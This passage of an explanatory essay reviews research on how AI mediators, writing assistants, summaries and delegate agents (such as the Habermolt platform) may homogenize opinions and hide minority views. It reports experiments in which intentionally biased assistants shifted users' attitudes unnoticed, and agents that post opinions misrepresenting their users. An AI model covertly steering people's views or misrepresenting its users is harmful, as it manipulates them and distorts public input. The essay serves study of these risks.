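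People also don't always need to like each other first, as the Colorado dialogue on HIV policy showed. The activists and fundamentalist Christians needed enough restraint to stay in the room. The argument therefore supports getting hostility below the level at which people walk out, which is a much more modest target than maximizing warmth. Once Ella and Frank are willing to discuss Friday evenings, a tool still designed to raise their ratings has an incentive to change the subject.

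## Do these tools make people's opinions more alike?

If a hundred councils gave the same tool to a hundred streets, it could change how much opinions vary across the country. Homogenization is a loss of variety in opinions or arguments, within a group or across groups, and it can happen in three ways. Opinions can converge within a group, as when Ana and Ben both move towards closing their street on Sundays. Different groups can reach the same conclusion, as when residents of all hundred streets choose Sunday closure, although some streets have a Sunday market. The range of arguments can also narrow, so that people on every street argue about children and deliveries and nobody mentions disabled passengers, even if they are as divided as before.

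A tool can broaden each group's discussion while making different groups' discussions more alike. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, groups without the bot averaged 14.7 distinct arguments in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second. Groups with the bot averaged 16.2 in the first and between 16.2 and 17.4 in the second, depending on how the researchers labelled the bot. But the bot took all its additions from one list, which the researchers had compiled from a survey of 66 experts. If many groups used it, their discussions could become more similar.

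### Learning and conformity

When opinions in a group converge, people are learning if they move because of a fact or reason they can assess, and conforming if they move because of where the others stand. Suppose Ben stops objecting to a Monday closure and signs the agreement. His signature doesn't show whether he checked his records and found that he has few deliveries on Mondays, or noticed that the other three had already signed.

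A researcher could find out whether Ben had learned from the records or only conformed by removing each possible cause. If he had learned from the records, he would object again once he found out they were wrong. If he had only conformed, he would be more likely to object once he could answer in private.

In Solomon Asch's experiments, people followed a wrong majority much less often when even one other person dissented. According to the "spiral of silence" theory, people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes the majority look larger and discourages others who disagree from speaking. An AI facilitator that announces an emerging agreement after two minutes could start such a spiral. Collecting people's opinions privately first makes that less likely.

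Adding arguments doesn't necessarily get quiet people to speak. The bot had no detectable effect on how equally people participated in either experiment, although its designers expected it to make participation more equal. In the second experiment, participants rated the discussion as less representative under three of the four labels. A tool can also make opinions more alike without being designed to, as Li and colleagues' reflection chatbot may have done.

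### One mediator for a hundred groups

Suppose a mediator typically pushes a group's result 5 percentage points away from where the members' own reasons would have taken it. Whether other streets use the same mediator makes no difference to a single street, but it matters when a government averages the results from a hundred streets. If each street has its own mediator and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel out, and the average is off by about 5 / √100 = 0.5 points. If all the streets share one mediator that makes the same error on every street, the average is still off by 5 points.

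Real mediators would fall somewhere in between. If r is the correlation between any two mediators' errors and n is the number of groups, then

error of the average = 5 × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)

| Correlation between errors | Error of the average of 100 groups (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.77 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 5.0 |

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The models come from different companies, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research.

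This figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro measured error as the gap between a forecast and the outcome, which was either 0 or 1. By that measure, two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome would give them both the same error. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that models can agree more than chance predicts because some questions are harder than others, so whether they agree "too much" depends on the baseline. A fairer baseline here would be individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

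Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd moved in the models' direction. But it was also moving towards the truth, and once Spiro accounted for this, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that there was no effect, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting one of the size Spiro estimated. The crowd was also more accurate than the models, so it had little reason to copy them.

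Councils might still all choose the same mediator, because it could be the best one available to each. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to every decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. Readers may then become overconfident in the evidence through what Enríquez and colleagues describe as "correlation neglect", the habit of treating related sources as independent. A minister who received a hundred similar statements from a hundred streets might see overwhelming public support, even though the mediator caused part of the similarity.

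One advantage of a shared error is that engineers can correct it everywhere at once. But someone has to find it first, which requires comparison groups without the tool, like those that revealed the steered charity allocations.

Like-minded groups may be especially easy for AI to influence. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions and found that a neutral AI adviser had more effect on groups of similar people than on mixed ones. They suggest this is because similar people would otherwise have reinforced each other's views. The simulated people were all language models, so the finding is a hypothesis to test on real groups.

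### Writing assistants

Experiments on writing assistants offer more direct evidence that a shared tool can move many people in the same direction. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

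Williams-Ceci and colleagues confirmed this in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people (*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, 2026). People's attitudes on topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons moved towards the position that the autocomplete suggestions favoured, and most people noticed neither the bias nor its influence. Warning them before or after they wrote made no difference. The suggestions had more influence as autocomplete than as a block of text to read, so the information in them can't explain the whole effect.

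*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with an opinionated assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing its suggestions. On her own, Carla would probably begin a submission to the council with her father's hospital visits. If the assistant opens with "A closed street is a safer street for children", she may spend the paragraph agreeing or disagreeing with that.

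The assistants in these experiments were biased on purpose, so an ordinary one might influence opinions less. Röttger and colleagues tested ordinary ones in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI judged the writers on 29 attributes, such as confidence, anger and education. On 22, the ratings of AI-assisted paragraphs were more alike than those of unassisted ones. Writers who had seemed unsure of themselves gained the most apparent confidence, about 18 points out of 100, while those who had already seemed confident gained about 3.

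But the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme. Both results are possible because supporters and opponents of a policy can sound more certain while writing in the same fluent, cheerful style. AI-assisted paragraphs were also slightly more persuasive. Another 7,996 readers rated their agreement with proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each one, and AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did. This wouldn't necessarily make opinions more alike, since a paragraph could argue for either side. Readers' impressions of the writers matter too, because a council often knows residents only through what they write. It could conclude that the street has two confident camps when many people are unsure.

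### How similar are different models' answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models come close to all giving the same answers. If they did, switching models wouldn't restore variety. In the paper's best-known example, 25 models were each asked 50 times to write a metaphor about time. The responses reportedly formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

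In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern, with one dominant idea and a long tail of uncommon ones. When they put a similar request to 15 newer models, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river and 13.6% used a weaver, and dozens of other images appeared less often. Of the answers that the original researchers had shared with them, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving.

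They also questioned the similarity scores. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same question scored above 0.8, which the study treated as evidence of convergence. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs scored that high even when the two answers expressed different ideas, because they shared a topic, a length and a style. Some excess similarity remains, though less than the original figures suggest. There is also no reliable set of human answers for comparison. The original study collected none, and Schaeffer and colleagues set aside a small sample of their own because they suspected language models had written most of it. People have called time a river since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a human habit.

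Other studies measure facts and explanations, which matter more to a council than metaphors. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models often reduce many valid answers to a few standard ones. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared models' claims on 155 topics, covering 12 countries. The variety of claims had generally grown over time, but every system still offered less variety than a basic web search. These findings are good evidence that residents who prepare with a chatbot will encounter fewer ideas than those who search, but not that the problem is getting worse.

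### Minority views in summaries

Even if residents' submissions vary, a summary can hide that variety from the council. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries by 18 language models. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and 4,500 human ratings of summaries. They used the ratings to train a program that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

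For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'. The summaries represented people who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. When the researchers used software to pick out unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. As a check, they also split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, and the gap was at most 0.002.

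These gaps are modest but not trivial, since the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only about 0.07 in overall score. The scoring program is imperfect, though. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

The two ways of finding minorities picked out mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. Many who thought they were in the minority had written hesitantly about common concerns. The software found people with rare arguments, such as one who thought tariffs helped to restart conversations about race. These people often didn't know their views were unusual. A council that protected only people who said they held a minority view would miss most of the rare arguments.

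### Groups made up of language models

Some projects use language models as the participants. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner tested how such groups behave, using 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. Each of the 1,980 runs involved five AI agents, and in two thirds of the runs the agents discussed the topic between two surveys. To measure how much opinions varied, Flechtner turned each agent's survey answers into a list of numbers and calculated the average distance between pairs of lists.

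| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in citizens' assemblies | 18.8 | 17.6 |
| Language models with a basic prompt | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Language models with a detailed prompt | 6.5 | 6.8 |

The model groups began with about a third as much variety of opinion as the human assemblies. The assemblies then lost only about 6% of their variety, while the model groups became slightly more varied. The human figure is a useful baseline for judging other tools, because a tool that removed half of a group's variety would have a very different effect from ordinary deliberation.

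The models' DRI, which measures how well agreement on reasons matches agreement on choices, rose by about 0.03 with the detailed prompt, compared with 0.10 for people. Flechtner argues that even this small gain isn't evidence that the models had reconciled different views, because they had few differences to begin with. In the transcripts, the agents rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly developed different parts of a shared one. The index rose most on a local question about a bridge and fell on some ethical questions, such as a Swedish city's policy on begging.

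Part of the gap in variety may arise because Flechtner set the models to always give their most probable answers, which makes copies of the same model respond more alike. But groups that mixed models from different companies still reached only 9.5.

In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents different character profiles, based on clusters of real participants' answers. This made the agents more varied, and the starting distance rose to 27.7, higher than among people. However, the DRI didn't improve. The agents came to agree more about reasons but not about choices, whereas people had come to agree more about both, especially choices. The pilot is small, but it suggests that a group of agents can start with varied views and still not reason about them as people do.

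### Habermolt: sending an AI to deliberate

These results matter for *Habermolt*, a platform where AI agents deliberate for people. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions at regular intervals without asking the user, write an opinion from its notes, propose group statements and rank other agents' proposals. The platform uses the Schulze method to choose the winning statement from these rankings.

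If Carla's agent had interviewed her about her job and politics, it might have no notes about her father. It would then have to rely on whatever its language model usually produces about street closures, and so would Ana's and Ben's agents.

Data from the platform fit this worry. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and people willing to complete an interview may have more distinctive views. Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores like these also partly reflect the shared question. The difference between the two figures is therefore more informative than either one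 alone.

Users can correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email shows them something their agent did that may misrepresent them. But only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions ever revised one.

Agreement among such agents is therefore weak evidence that their users agree. In Shao's replays of human discussions, models agreed too much on a logic puzzle, which is another reason for caution. The agents could still help Carla prepare, for example by telling her that a discussion about her street has opened and drafting questions for her. Interviewing Carla on the topic before her agent gives each opinion, and asking for her approval afterwards, would make the agent more faithful to her views but would take up much of the time it was meant to save.

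### Which remedies help?

Using several models is the simplest remedy, but the evidence for it is weak. In Flechtner's study, mixing models from different companies raised the starting distance from about 6.5 to 9.5, which is only half the human figure. On Habermolt, the agents that users ran themselves presumably used a wider range of models than the platform's own agents, but the opinions they wrote were just as similar to one another (0.747).

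Changing the prompt has mixed results. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for less obvious metaphors, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Even when Röttger and colleagues told an assistant to preserve the writer's stance, its paragraphs made people seem more extreme.

They had more success when they generated several drafts and chose the one whose stance a trained model predicted would be closest to the writer's own. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI's text to their own in only 49% of cases, down from 59%, partly, it seems, because the chosen drafts also sounded less confident and less clear. A developer who chose between versions of the tool by user approval would probably drop this fix.

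Publishing dissent next to the summary deals with the loss more directly. Beth Simone Noveck, in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), proposes that AI summaries of public input preserve disagreement, let readers trace claims back to what people said, and let those people contest the result. These proposals are untested. Asch's finding about a single dissenter gives some reason to expect that a visible objection would make it easier for others to disagree. But if a language model chooses which objections to publish, it may leave out the same rare arguments. Fulay and Roy found that AI-generated voices for absent people could be too general, so the published dissent should come from real residents, in their own words where possible.

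Traceable sources help readers catch invented or distorted claims. If the summary says that residents worry about parking, a link can take the council to Carla's comment. But these links don't expose omissions, because no sentence links to a comment that the summary left out. The council would also need links from comments to the summary, so that each resident could look up their own comment and see where, if anywhere, the summary used it.

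Human checks work poorly when they are optional. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers left most of the AI's paragraphs unchanged, and hardly anyone on Habermolt corrected an agent. The Habermas Machine instead required every member to criticize the draft, and minority views then gained weight in the group statement. These systems differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a council could easily try this by asking each resident "Which of your points is missing?" before it adopts a summary.
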